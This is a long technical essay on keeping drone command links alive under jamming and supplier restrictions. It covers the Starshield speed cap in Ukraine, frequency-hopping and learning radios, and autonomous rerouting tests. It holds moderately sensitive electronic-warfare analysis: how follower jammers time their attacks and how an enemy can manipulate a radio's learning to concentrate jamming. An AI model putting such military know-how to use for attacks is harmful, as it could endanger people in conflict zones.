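The cap hurt strike drones because they normally fly at about twice that speed. Slowing from 320 km/h to 160 km/h doubles the time a drone needs to cover 150 km within reach of Russian air defences, from 28 minutes to 56. The size of the losses is uncertain. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, told an interviewer that Ukraine was losing more drones but declined to say how many more. ForUA's *Сирський відповів на запитання про обмеження Starshield в Україні* summarises the interview. The accounts of damage come from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, who know the effects at first hand but also want the cap lifted.

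Nobody has accepted responsibility for the October slowdown. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that the US government controls Starshield. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered the slowdown, while officials quoted in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) said the order came from the White House. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, denied that and said such decisions were Musk's. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported on 2 December that, according to Kyiv, SpaceX blamed a technical issue.

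By late November the cap reportedly applied only over occupied land. A technical fault would be unlikely to follow a front line so closely, although some pilots reached 125 miles an hour over occupied areas and others lost the connection at low speed.

Whoever gave the order, a pilot with working equipment and no jammer nearby could lose a drone because of a decision made in another country. Earlier, in September 2022, Musk had refused a Ukrainian request for Starlink support for an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX's control over the service has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026, after Russian forces fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones, the company made terminals in Ukraine restart if they exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes.

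A cognitive radio would have been little use against the speed cap, because there was no jammer to detect and changing channels would not have changed the provider's rules. Slowing down often kept the link but made the drones easier for Russian gunners to hit. One Ukrainian manufacturer has since announced a satellite-controlled drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, safely below the limit.

Ukraine has also looked for other suppliers. The Israeli service HiSKY works inside Russia, where Starshield does not, but it needs specialists on hand during a mission. OneWeb, a European service, has a much smaller network and more expensive terminals. Many Ukrainian drones would have to go back to the factory before they could use either service. Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield* reports that Kyiv was trying in October to obtain an aircraft version of Starshield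 that has no speed limit but costs considerably more. This version would still leave Ukraine dependent on the same company and government.

### When a stronger link is enough

A stronger link can remove the need for an on-board decision when the cause of the trouble is known and won't change in response. If a ridge blocks the signal, a relay above it solves the problem completely. On a short flight over open ground, a drone connected by optical fibre has no radio channel to choose and no jammer to avoid. In such cases, software that takes over from the pilot requires more testing and provides little benefit.

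Against an enemy or an unreliable supplier, a stronger link mostly postpones the decision about what the drone should do when communication fails. The jammer's crew can get new equipment, the supplier can change the terms, and the fibre can snap. The drone then falls back on whatever the pilot chose before take-off. The link may fail less often than a plain radio would, but it may also fail 150 km away over hostile territory instead of 5 km from the pilot, close enough for someone to walk out and collect the drone.

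The Starshield cap is better evidence for having a second link that fails for different reasons, such as a mesh network behind a satellite terminal, than for on-board target tracking. Supporters of delegation can fairly cite the cap as a reason for tracking, but tracking would cover only the end of the flight. A drone sent to find a fuel truck somewhere along a road still needs someone to look at the video and choose the truck, unless software makes that choice too, which is a far larger step.

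Even with a second link, some decisions must be left to the drone. Unless the drone listens on both links all the time, the pilot cannot tell it to switch once the first has failed, so its own computer has to detect the loss and switch to the second.

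## Letting the radio change its own channel, power and signal

Many drones have only one radio link. When it meets interference, the radio's software can still change the channel, the transmitting power or the way the signal carries data. A wrong choice usually loses only a few packets, so this is the easiest decision to hand from the pilot to software. However, the drone's radio is only one end of the link, and an enemy can watch how it responds.

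### From sensing to checking

In the earlier example, the drone is 10 km from its pilot, and a 10-watt jammer 2 km beyond the drone blocks the pilot's commands. The drone's radio first *senses* by measuring the power on its own channel and on others. Most small radios cannot measure one channel while they receive on another, so sensing takes time away from receiving commands. Checking 16 channels for a millisecond each uses about a third of the 50 milliseconds between blocks of commands.

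The radio then has to detect that something is wrong, usually by comparing the measured power with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches weaker interference but causes more false alarms. Jayaweera, whose design is meant for satellites, sets a false alarm rate and then uses the test that misses the fewest real signals at that rate. His radios also check that the free spectrum is in one continuous block, because a 20 MHz signal can use four free 5 MHz channels only if they are side by side.

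Next the radio *classifies* the interference, because different jammers need different responses. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a receiver design for drone telemetry, considers four common types of jammer against a radio that hops among eight channels. The table lists each type and adds the most obvious response.

| Jammer | Behaviour | Share of transmissions it meets | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage | Covers the whole band | All | More power, a slower signal or a better-aimed antenna |
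| Fixed | Covers a quarter of the channels | 25% | Avoid those channels |
| Sweep | Visits the channels without looking for the radio | 12.5% | Move to the channel it has just left |
| Follower | Finds the radio's new channel and goes there | Depends on its speed | Leave sooner, and unpredictably |

A single power reading cannot distinguish these types of jammer. Yang and colleagues suggest recognising a sweep by time-frequency analysis, which shows how power moves between frequencies over time. The radio has to monitor the band long enough to detect this movement. Until then, it may mistake a sweeping jammer for a fixed one and switch to the channel the jammer will reach next.

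The radio can now choose a response. Against a barrage jammer it has no clean channel to move to, but the jammer has to split its power across all the channels. Ten watts spread over 32 channels puts only 1/32 of the power in each. That lowers the jamming-to-signal ratio at the drone from 24 dB to 9 dB, just within the 10 dB that the radios in this example tolerate, so the pilot's orders get through on any of the 32.

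If the jammer concentrates on one channel and the radios cannot leave it, the pilot's transmitter can send more slowly. Against noise-like jamming, sending each bit for 25 times as long over the same bandwidth helps as much as transmitting with 25 times the power. A command link of 100 kilobits per second would drop to 4 kilobits per second, and a block of commands that took 50 milliseconds would take 1.25 seconds. That is fast enough for ordering the drone to turn back but too slow for steering it by hand.

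The two radios still have to agree on the new setting, switch together and check that packets are arriving. If packets are still missing, the cycle starts again. Designers also have to make the radio wait briefly before reacting, because one that left its channel after every lost packet would spend most of its time switching channels.

### Why both ends have to move

If the drone's receiver finds channel 1 jammed and retunes to channel 5 on its own, it escapes the jammer but loses the uplink, because the pilot's transmitter is still on channel 1. Power is simpler to change, since either transmitter can raise it without warning the other end. The receiver does need to know about a change of modulation, but a short header in a fixed format can specify how to decode the rest of the message.

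In this example the downlink still works, so the drone can send the ground station a message to move to channel 5. It cannot confirm that the message arrived, because the reply would have to come over the jammed uplink. The drone can repeat the message several times and specify when to switch, which makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the two will end up on different channels. If the jammer also blocks the downlink, the drone cannot send the message.

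Two radios can change channels together without sending a message if they follow a shared schedule. Both store the same secret sequence of channels before take-off and use their clocks to time each change. If the clocks drift apart by one part in a million, radios that hop 2,000 times a second are a whole hop out of step after 500 seconds, so they need to synchronise their clocks whenever they are in contact.

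The radios can also drop a badly jammed channel from the sequence, which again requires a message. But if that message is lost, they lose contact only during the dropped channel's turns, provided the software leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged.

Backup channels are cruder and need less precise clocks. Before the flight, someone loads three alternatives into both radios, with a rule for when to use them. After losing contact, the drone might listen on each channel in turn for 300 milliseconds, while the ground station calls briefly on all three during each 300-millisecond period. They would meet on the first clear channel the drone tried, within 0.9 seconds even if the enemy is jamming the other two. In the example, the ground station still receives perfect video, so it can't detect the failure from its own reception. The rule therefore has to make it switch when the drone reports that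 orders have stopped or when a run of acknowledgements is missing.

A network can also make the choice for both ends of the link. *A Novel Resource Allocation for Anti-jamming in Cognitive-UAVs* (Krayani, Alam and colleagues, 2022) simulates a drone on a mobile network whose base station assigns it one block of spectrum at a time. The drone learns which blocks the jammer is attacking and sends the base station updates. A computer on the ground, not the drone or the pilot, then makes the final decision using the drone's measurements. The assignment still has to reach the drone over the link under attack.

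With any of these methods, the pilot acts mostly before take-off, loading the sequence, the backups or the list of permitted channels. Whether the pilot could do more during the flight depends on how quickly the radios have to change channels.

### How fast a jammer can follow

India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) is developing a jammer to counter cognitive radios and mobile mesh networks, according to The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios*. The requirements are for a large vehicle-mounted system that covers 30 to 6,000 MHz in every direction, has a range of 20 km and can counter radios making up to 2,000 frequency hops a second. An officer told the newspaper that older jammers, which concentrate power in fixed bands, can be less effective against radios that change so rapidly.

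DRDO is still looking for Indian companies to help design the system, so these are targets rather than results. DRDO's *Electronic Warfare* also lists smart jamming against software-defined and cognitive military radios as a development task. Both pages are good evidence that a large military expects to face such radios, but not that jamming would defeat them.

At 2,000 hops a second, each hop lasts 500 microseconds. A follower jammer has to hear the pilot's signal on its new channel and then send noise to the drone, so the total path is longer than the direct one from pilot to drone. If the jammer is 10 km beyond the drone on a straight line from the pilot, the extra distance is 20 km, which takes radio waves about 67 microseconds. With no other delay, the jammer would still cover 433 of the 500 microseconds, or 87% of the hop. If it is only 2 km beyond the drone, the extra distance is 4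 km and the delay is about 13 microseconds.

Distance therefore gives the radios little protection at this hopping speed, and how much of each hop is jammed depends on how long the jammer's equipment takes to find the new channel and tune to it. If that takes 250 microseconds, a jammer whose signal path is 20 km longer covers only 37% of the hop, and error correction may repair some of the damage. If it takes more than 433 microseconds, the jammer misses the hop completely.

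Radios can also hop faster. *Ultra-CAN* models hops lasting 160 to 10 microseconds, or 6,250 to 100,000 hops a second, all well above the rate in DRDO's requirements. A follower that needs 40 microseconds to react would hit three quarters of a 160-microsecond hop and none of a 40-microsecond one. But shorter hops waste more time on retuning and require more closely synchronized clocks. With the same drift of one part in a million, radios on 10-microsecond hops would be a whole hop apart after 10 seconds.

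A person who needs two seconds to react, which is quicker than NASA's planning figures for remote pilots, would miss 4,000 hops at the Indian rate. This is a reason not to ask the pilot, but it doesn't justify a radio that learns, because a preset schedule hops just as fast without sensing anything. A learning radio has to do better than a good schedule, and the natural benchmark is random hopping.

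### Learning to avoid a pattern

Random hopping treats all channels alike, while a radio that learns looks for a pattern in the jamming. Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries an action, receives a number as its reward and gradually comes to prefer the actions that pay best. In the version called Q-learning, the software keeps a table with one value for each action in each situation. The value, Q, estimates the reward that the action will bring, including later rewards. After each attempt the software updates it:

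**new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)**

The learning rate α sets how far one result can shift the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Both are between 0 and 1.

Jayaweera applied this to a radio facing a sweeping jammer. The situation is the band in use, the action is the band to move to, and the reward is the time before the jammer arrives there. A smaller example has three channels and a jammer that moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, one channel per step. The radio moves whenever the jammer reaches its channel. All values start at zero, and α and γ are both 0.5.

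| Jammer reaches radio on | Radio moves to | Steps before next hit | New Q for that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 1 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5 |
| Channel 2 | Channel 1 | 2 | 0.5 × (2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.125 |
| Channel 1 | Channel 3 | 2 | 0.5 × (2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1 |
| Channel 3 | Channel 2 | 2 | 0.5 × (2 + 0.5 × 1.125) ≈ 1.28 |

After four hits, the highest-valued move from each channel is to the one the jammer has just left, which is the best move available. The radio now gets two clear steps every time, while a random choice between the other two channels would average 1.5.

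The radio's third move, to channel 3, depended partly on chance. The radio had already given the move from channel 1 to channel 2 a value of 0.5, while the move to channel 3 still had a value of zero, so software that always picked the highest value would never have tried channel 3. Learning programs therefore make a random choice now and then, which engineers call exploration. On a command link, each random choice may cause the drone to miss an order from the pilot.

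In Jayaweera's tests on two real frequency ranges, each divided into five bands, the learned tables gave the best move from every band. With five bands, the best move gives the radio four steps before the jammer reaches it, and a random move gives an average of 2.5. A later version of his software averaged 3.9 in simulation, which is close to perfect, but a sweep is about the easiest jamming pattern to handle.

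### What the drone simulations found

In a 2022 simulation, Krayani and colleagues replaced Q-learning with active inference, a method from neuroscience. The drone first learns what its commands look like without jamming. In flight, it predicts the next signal and measures how far the prediction is from the signal it receives. If the fit is poor, the drone lowers its probability of choosing that block of spectrum again and divides the lost probability equally among the other blocks. One bad result therefore changes many estimates, whereas Q-learning changes a single entry in its table.

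The simulated drone had 50 blocks to choose from and faced a jammer four times as strong as its signal. Krayani and colleagues compared their active inference method with random hopping and Q-learning against constant, sweeping and random jammers. Their method learned faster than Q-learning and ended up performing better than both. This is plausible for the constant and sweeping jammers, but a lasting advantage over random hopping is puzzling for the random jammer, which leaves no pattern to learn unless the software met the same random sequence more than once. The drone also had perfect knowledge of how its radio channel behaved, and the team left jammers that react to the drone for later research.

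Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, studied a jammer that counts how often the drone goes from each channel to each of the others and uses the counts to predict its next move. Engineers call this a first-order Markov jammer because its prediction depends only on the drone's latest channel. The drone used a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. It lost two points for each hit by the jammer, earned up to about one for a clean signal and received a small bonus for using all 16 channels evenly.

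Over 1,500 hops, the drone avoided the jammer 96.29% of the time when the jamming was slightly stronger than the signal and 97.27% when it was half as strong. The team ran no other method for comparison. If a jammer covers one of 16 channels, random hopping would avoid it 15 times in 16, or 93.75% of the time, so learning gained about three percentage points over random hopping.

The drone avoided the jammer more often than it would have by uniform random hopping, although Grekhov and colleagues describe its learned behaviour as close to that. The success rates in their table of training progress make most sense as running totals. If they are, the jammer hit 42 of the first 600 hops and only 2 of the next 800, where random hopping would have lost about 50. The network seems to have found a weakness in this particular jammer. Perhaps the jammer, which keeps a record of every past move, kept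 targeting patterns that the drone had already dropped. A jammer that gave more weight to recent moves might remove the advantage.

Some of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. Grekhov and colleagues present as a key discovery that the jammer's power matters much less than its ability to predict. But they count a hop as successful whenever the jammer is on a different channel, however strong it is, so power could hardly have affected the score. They also say that with light error correction, fewer than one in 100 billion 100-kilobit packets are lost, but their own table shows losses of 12 to 14%. Short packets, which are more like commands, did much better. For 1,000-bit packets, a code that repairs two errors cut the loss from 1.28% to about 0.005%.

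The largest gap in Grekhov and colleagues' model is that it contains no ground radio that has to find the drone's next channel. They conclude that the drone needs no shared keys or synchronisation, but a channel sequence that the jammer cannot predict is just as hard for the pilot's radio to predict, unless that radio shares a secret or exchanges messages with the drone. The drone also needs feedback after each hop on whether the jammer disrupted its signal, and this usually comes from the receiver, over the same contested link.

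Neither team ran flight tests. Rieser's group tested its radios against a real jammer in 2004, which makes its evidence better in that respect, but those radios did not change channel. Yang and colleagues, who cite more than 130 works, still list slow training and doubtful performance against unfamiliar jammers among the unsolved engineering problems. Learning therefore beats random hopping against some simulated jammers, but none of these studies shows that it would keep a pilot connected to a drone in the air.

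### When the enemy learns too

Critics can object that real jamming crews will not behave like the simulated jammers used in training. Supporters can reply that the radio can build on what it has already learned and keep learning in flight. Yang and colleagues describe transfer learning, in which software carries over values from earlier training and adjusts them to new conditions.

Learning in flight can also be fairly quick. If the drone in the 2026 simulation hopped once every 50 milliseconds, its first 600 hops would take 30 seconds. But the jammer hit 25 of the first 200 hops, twice the rate for random hopping. The drone would have done better to hop at random for those first ten seconds, which matters if it is near the ground.

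An enemy who changes tactics is harder to counter. In the three-channel example, suppose the jammer reverses its sweep after the values have settled at 4 for each good move and 3 for each poor one. Every move the radio has learned now takes it to the channel the jammer will visit next, and the radio must be hit eight more times before it prefers the right move on all three channels. Until then, it gets one clear step per move, while choosing at random would average 1.5. A jamming crew that noticed this could reverse the sweep again as soon as the radio caught up.

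Jayaweera warns that a smart jammer can learn a radio's habits if the radio changes bands only after being jammed. His later software tries to move the radio just before that happens. One part follows the jammer from band to band to learn to predict its movements, and another uses those predictions to decide when and where the radio should transmit. He expects the design to be very robust against smart jammers, but he tested it only against a sweeping jammer.

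A radio can also defend itself by misleading the jammer. Yang and colleagues describe transmitters that send decoy signals or occasionally make a poor choice on purpose, so that the enemy predicts wrongly. Hopping at random also protects the radio, because even a clever jammer can't predict its next move. Random hopping can't take advantage of a predictable jammer, but it may be safer against an unknown enemy.

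The enemy can also manipulate what the radio learns, a central concern of Krayani's doctoral thesis, *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022). Suppose a radio has four channels and avoids any that fail often. An enemy jams three of them for a minute, until the radio settles on the fourth, and then moves all its power there. That channel now gets four times the power it would if the enemy had to spread its jamming evenly across all four. An enemy that wanted to locate the transmitter could listen on that channel instead.

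Krayani proposes giving the radio a better model of normal signals so that it detects an attack sooner. This helps the radio recognise interference, but the interference in the example is real, and the radio should avoid it. Limiting how much the radio can learn is a more useful protection. Designers can require it to keep using every permitted channel some of the time, or have it gradually discard what it learned earlier. They can also freeze the learning before take-off, which makes the radio easier to test but leaves it unable to adapt to a new jammer. Each of these limits removes some of the benefit of learning.

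### Friendly radios on the same channels

Jayaweera also simulated several radios that had to avoid one another as well as a sweeping jammer. When two radios shared six bands, their probabilities of being jammed were 3.6% and 5.6% with learning, and 56% for both when they chose bands at random. Four radios in 16 bands had rates between 4% and 8% with learning and between 61% and 69% without. A single radio choosing at random had a rate of only 1.8%, so most of the interference in the simulations with several radios probably came from the other radios.

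This is the strongest result for learning in any of these studies, and it concerns friendly radios more than enemy ones. But every radio in the simulation ran the same software, and there were always more bands than radios. A nearby radio on a fixed schedule would not adjust to the others in the same way.

Yang and colleagues describe training the software on measurements from every drone in a group, then letting each drone decide by itself in flight. This should reduce collisions between the group's own transmissions, but it doesn't protect radio users outside the group, so their channels still have to be kept off the permitted list.

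### The price of a louder signal

Raising the power needs no coordination, but it makes the transmitter easier to find. In free space, the distance at which a receiver can pick up a signal grows with the square root of the power. Increasing it from 1 watt to 25, which restored the uplink in the worked example, lets an enemy detect the transmitter from five times as far away. DRDO wants its jammer to find the direction of transmitters as well as jam them.

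Yang and colleagues mention hiding the signal instead, by spreading it so thinly over a wide band that it falls below the background noise. One design they cite cut the probability of interception a thousandfold by also changing the spreading codes over a hidden channel. But spreading needs more bandwidth or a lower data rate, so it suits commands better than video. Software can also make a transmitter harder to detect by turning down its power whenever the link is strong, which a busy pilot may forget to do.

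When a jammer blocks the uplink, the transmitter beside the pilot needs more power, and the stronger signal may help an enemy locate and attack the pilot. The pilot therefore has good reason to set the maximum power before the flight or approve each increase during it. Approving increases during the flight is practical because the order to raise the power does not have to cross the jammed link.

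## Letting the drone change its route to save the link

Young watched a test drone repeatedly fly through a corner where its radio link was poor. In his 2012 dissertation at Virginia Tech, he blamed the lack of contact between engineers who wrote vehicle-steering software and those who built cognitive radios. The steering software ignored radio measurements when it planned a movement.

He started from two premises. The first is that a vehicle's movement affects its communication, just as a phone may drop out on the same stretch of road every morning. The second is that the need to communicate affects where a vehicle should go. A drone is mostly a way of carrying sensors, and its pictures are worth little if they never reach anyone. The best route for the camera may be a poor one for the radio, so software that plans for only one can easily spoil the other.

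Other researchers had already made robots move to improve their signal. Young describes work by Lindhé and Johansson, whose robots communicated better on average when they spent slightly longer in places with good reception. Small drones in a German project spread out or drew together to keep their signal strength between two limits. Young objected that these systems adjusted only their movement, not their radios. He wanted a single controller for both, which he called unified multi-domain decision making.

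### Four objectives and 1,152 options

Young designed his controller for a small drone that circles a fixed route, looking for targets and avoiding hostile observers. He tested it on a wheeled LEGO robot instead of a drone. The robot followed black lines on an indoor track and carried a radio package that cost less than $250. On each lap it chose one of three paths, which were about 1.2, 1.6 and 2.2 metres long. Yellow cards represented targets and red cards represented hostile observers. A stationary radio nearby received the robot's data.

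Before each lap the software chose a path, one of eight data rates from 2 to 125 kilobits per second, one of four transmitter powers up to 50 milliwatts, and one of 12 motor settings. That makes 3 × 8 × 4 × 12 = 1,152 combinations. The software worked out how each would do on four objectives:

- **Targets seen:** a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the number of targets and falls with the number of hostile observers. Five targets and one observer scored 0.6, and five targets and three observers scored 0.4.
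- **Time:** how long the lap should take, based on the length of the path and earlier runs at each motor setting. More motor power was not always faster. A 76 cm test run took about 4.1 seconds at setting 45 and 6 seconds at setting 75, because the robot overshot the line and had to find it again.
- **Bit error rate:** the share of bits that the receiver should get wrong, given the transmitter's power, the data rate and the noise.
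- **Packets delivered:** how many packets the radio could send during the lap. Despite the name, this counts packets whether or not they arrive.

The software first discards any option if another is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. A quick lap with few packets and a slow lap with many can both remain, because each is better than the other in one respect. The software then picks one of the remaining options at random and checks that its target score is at least 0.1 and its bit error rate is at most 25%. If the option fails either check, the software picks another. If it finds none that passes, it uses an option outside these limits.

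The learning step gives the chosen option a score, with time, errors and packets each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

**score = targets − time − errors + packets**

If the new option scores higher than the one from the previous lap, the robot adopts it. Otherwise it repeats the old one, as long as the conditions on that path have not changed. After five repeats, or three in the live tests, the robot drives the other paths again to update its readings.

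For simplicity, Young gave all four objectives the same weight, so if time and errors are equal, a lap that finds every target but sends no packets scores the same as one that finds no targets but sends the most packets. A pilot looking for a missing child would not accept that trade-off. Someone who knows what the flight is for has to set the weights, even if the software then makes every choice.

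### What the LEGO robot did

The robot explored each of the three paths for one lap and then began to choose. The table shows each new option it adopted in a 20-lap simulation and in two live runs of 10 laps. For the second live run, Young transmitted a weak signal that raised the background noise by about 9 dB.

| Test | Lap | Path | Data rate | Expected time | Packets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
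| Simulation | 4 | 2.2 m | 9.6 kbit/s | 13.1 s | 31 | 0.23 |
| Simulation | 5 | 1.6 m | 57.6 kbit/s | 9.3 s | 29 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | 10 | 1.2 m | 125 kbit/s | 7.4 s | 24 | 0.60 |
| Live | 4 | 2.2 m | 57.6 kbit/s | 15.0 s | 46 | 0.36 |
| Live | 5 | 1.6 m | 38.4 kbit/s | 9.6 s | 29 | 0.57 |
| Live, more noise | 4 | 1.6 m | 4.8 kbit/s | 13.9 s | 26 | 0.32 |
| Live, more noise | 5 | 1.2 m | 9.6 kbit/s | 9.9 s | 23 | 0.47 |
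| Live, more noise | 6 | 1.6 m | 125 kbit/s | 12.2 s | 39 | 0.97 |

The simulation shows the kind of trade-off Young wanted. As the robot moved to shorter paths, it had less time to transmit, so it raised the data rate to make up some of the loss. The scores also improved each time. But the robot spent 7 of the 20 simulated laps exploring, and 5 of the 10 laps in the first live run. A drone that explored like this would have to fly through the bad corner, or past the hostile observers, to find out whether the corner was still bad or the observers were still there.

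Several of the live times match simulated ones to four decimal places, which is too close for a real robot. They must be the software's predictions, so the live results show what the robot chose but are little evidence of how well its link then worked.

The larger weakness is that no part of the track had poor reception. Young assumed the same signal loss on all three paths, and his tables list the same noise on all three in every live test. When he set the software to minimise only the bit error rate, it selected full power and the slowest data rate, and the path made no difference. The robot therefore never had to take a longer route to keep its link, which was the problem that prompted the research.

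Only one simulation gave the paths different noise levels, and in it the conditions changed at random on every lap. On lap 4 the software chose the longest path at the highest data rate because its last reading on that path had shown very little noise. By then the noise was 38 dB higher. Young's formula gives a bit error rate of about 49% in those conditions, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

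In the same simulation, the software broke its own limit on targets in five of its seven choices. Young accepted this because it kept the robot moving when a search for a better option might never end. But for the first of the five, the latest reading from the shortest path showed ten targets and three hostile observers, which earns the maximum score, so the software seems to have missed an acceptable option.

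The live tests also showed how a false reading can change a route. In one run, the score fell from 0.63 to just below zero on the third lap, although nothing on the track had changed. Young traced the drop to the robot's motion, which sometimes made its sensor count too many cards. Later in that run, he removed targets from two of the paths. The robot drove one of these paths on an outdated plan, detected the change, switched to the other on equally outdated information, and only then chose a plan that fitted the track.

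Young's one comparison with another method doesn't settle much. In the first simulation, 154 of the 1,152 options survived the first step of the decision rule. Young drew 50 options at random and reports that none of the 154 was among them. A random draw of that size would include about seven on average, and the odds of including none are roughly 1 in 1,300, so there may be a mistake in the check.

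Every option the software adopted used full transmitter power, because none of the objectives penalized power use. Young suggests adding an objective that does. Such an objective would be essential on a drone near an enemy.

The dissertation shows that one cheap computer can choose a path and radio settings together. Whether moving would save a real drone's link depends on where the drone is relative to the pilot and the jammer, which is easier to see if all three are on a line.

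### How far the drone has to retreat

In the running example, the drone is 10 km from the pilot, the jammer is 2 km beyond the drone, and the drone's radio can tolerate a jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) of up to 10 dB. As the drone flies back toward the pilot, the wanted signal gets stronger and the jamming gets weaker. The last column of the table gives the power the pilot's transmitter would need to restore the uplink if the drone retreated no further.

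| Drone to pilot | Drone to jammer | J/S with a 1 W transmitter | Transmitter power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 2 km | 24 dB | 25 W |
| 9 km | 3 km | 19.5 dB | 9 W |
| 8 km | 4 km | 16 dB | 4 W |
| 7 km | 5 km | 12.9 dB | 2 W |
| 6 km | 6 km | 10 dB | 1 W |

At 6 km the pilot regains control with no margin, but the drone is 4 km from where it was meant to be. Retreating to 5 km would lower the ratio to about 7 dB and leave some margin for a banked wing or a gust.

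The table is also the best argument for Young's single controller. The first 2 km of retreat cut the power needed from 25 watts to 4, but the next 2 km save only 3 watts more. A pilot with a 4-watt transmitter could keep the drone at 8 km, where it might still see its target through a zoom lens. Slowing the command link to a quarter of its data rate would have about the same effect as raising the power from 1 watt to 4. Software that could only move the drone would have to pull it back 4 km instead of 2.

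Flying sideways helps much less. Over open ground, the drone has to get at least as close to the pilot as it is to the jammer, and the shortest way to do that is to fly straight back. If it flew 10 km to the side instead, the ratio would still be almost 13 dB. In hilly terrain, the drone could use a ridge that blocks the jammer but not the pilot. The ridge would need to weaken the jamming by only 14 dB, and the drone might get behind one by descending a hundred metres.

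To plan such a move, the drone's computer would need a map and the jammer's position, but a single antenna that measures only power can't show which direction the jammer is in. A simpler rule is for the drone to retrace its path until it receives orders again, since it was still receiving them at the 6 km point on the way out. This rule requires no map, jammer position or learning, and a tester can check it in an afternoon.

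The rule also needs a point at which the drone stops changing its route to regain the link. If the drone returns to where it last received orders and still receives nothing, its position probably wasn't the cause. Moving farther won't fix a loose connector, and it may not help against a jammer on another drone, which could be following.

Retreat works less well when the jammer is 2 km behind the pilot and blocks the video instead of the pilot's orders. The drone would have to return to within 2 km of the pilot to restore the video, and it would not turn back on its own unless the ground station reported the failure. Orders still reach the drone, so the pilot can call it back.

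### The L3Harris and Shield AI tests

Two American defence companies are applying a similar idea to drones. In February 2025 L3Harris announced that it would work with Shield AI on drones that sense and respond to threats "while simultaneously executing physical and electromagnetic movements" (L3Harris, 2025). L3Harris supplies DiSCO, which collects and analyses radio signals from many sensors, and Shield AI supplies Hivemind, the software that flies the aircraft.

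The first test, in February 2026, was a simulation with some real equipment, including a software-defined radio and a drone that relayed communications. According to the March announcement by L3Harris (2026), DiSCO combined readings from several drones into one picture of the radio spectrum, and a drone running Hivemind used it to identify safe areas and manoeuvre. The company said the environment "replicated real-world conditions", but Taylor (2026), in *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI*, reported that all of it ran in a simulated mission.

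In April, L3Harris (2026) reported on a US Army experiment in which several drones carrying Deceptor, a small electronic warfare device, together detected, located and jammed radio transmitters. The announcement does not describe any drone changing its route.

The flight test followed in July. L3Harris (2026) says that drones carrying Deceptor sensed and characterised unknown threats on a live test range and shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind ran aboard a Green Wolf, an L3Harris drone built for electronic warfare. Hivemind commanded that aircraft and sent other drones following behind it through a safe zone with no human input. Some of the aircraft that changed course had therefore not encountered the threat themselves.

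The companies did not publish the number of aircraft or runs, the distances, the time from detection to the new route, or how often the software was wrong. They also did not say what the "electromagnetic threats" were. If the threats were radars, the drones may have turned to avoid being seen, and their command links may never have been in danger. The announcement does not mention any link that failed or was restored by a change of route. Shield AI's version (2026) makes the same claims, and a report by Army Technology adds no measurements.

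The test is evidence that software can use radio readings to reroute several real aircraft, but it provides very little evidence that rerouting saves command links. The evidence also comes from the companies that sell the product.

Sending one drone ahead to warn the others is still a good idea. In the line example, suppose a second drone is 5 km behind the first, 5 km from the pilot and 7 km from the jammer. It can receive signals from both the pilot and the first drone, and at 20 metres per second it has 50 seconds before it reaches the point where the uplink fails. If the first drone warns it in that time, it can turn without losing contact.

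But the pilot can also receive the first drone's transmissions, and can still command the second. A pilot who needs 8 seconds to decide would have 42 seconds left. Shield AI says that Hivemind shortens the time between sensing and deciding, which could matter a great deal when dozens of aircraft must be redirected at once but may not when there are only one or two. In 2025 L3Harris said DiSCO could analyse threat signals "within minutes". If the analysis still takes that long, waiting a few seconds for the pilot's approval would add little to the delay.

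### What a change of route costs

Speed is a much weaker argument for letting the drone choose its own route than for letting it change channels. Retreating 4 km at 20 metres per second takes 200 seconds, so a pilot's reaction time hardly matters. The drone has to decide for itself only when the order to turn back can't reach it. As long as a weak link still carries orders, the drone's computer can propose a new route and the pilot can accept or refuse it.

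Flying back to where the link works takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, and returning to the task takes just as long. A drone with 30 minutes of battery would use more than a fifth of it on the round trip, with its camera away from the target throughout. If nothing else has changed, the uplink will also fail again as soon as the drone passes 6 km. A drone programmed to always resume its task would fly back and forth until its battery ran down. It makes more sense for the drone to wait where the link returns and let the pilot decide whether the flight is still worth continuing.

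A drone that turns back along its own track can collide with aircraft behind it. If another drone is following 1 km behind at the same height, and both fly at 20 metres per second, they meet in 25 seconds. The danger is greater when one jammer cuts off a whole group, because the drones may all turn at once. Sending every aircraft through the same safe zone, as in the L3Harris test, also brings them closer together. Giving each drone its own height for the return reduces the risk, but someone has to assign the heights before take-off.

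Climbing is often the quickest way for a drone to regain a link blocked by a hill, but many countries keep small drones below about 120 metres. A detour can also cross a boundary that the drone's sensors cannot detect, such as the edge of an airport's airspace or a road closed for a parade. Young's software treated its limits as preferences and broke them when it found nothing better, which is tolerable on an indoor track. A drone's software must reject any route that breaks a height limit or crosses a boundary before it compares scores, even if that leaves no way to save the link.

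An automatic turn could surprise the pilot. In the line example the downlink still works, so the pilot would see the picture swing round without having ordered it. That could look like a fault, or like an enemy taking control. The pilot may push the stick forward to correct it, and if the stick is still forward when the uplink returns at 6 km, the drone will head straight back toward the jammer.

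Much of the surprise is avoidable. The drone can report that it has stopped receiving orders and will turn back in 10 seconds. The delay adds only 5% to the time the retreat takes. During that delay, the pilot may be able to raise the transmitter's power, which would make the retreat unnecessary, or warn the crew of the drone behind. When the uplink returns, the drone can ignore the stick until the pilot confirms that they have control.

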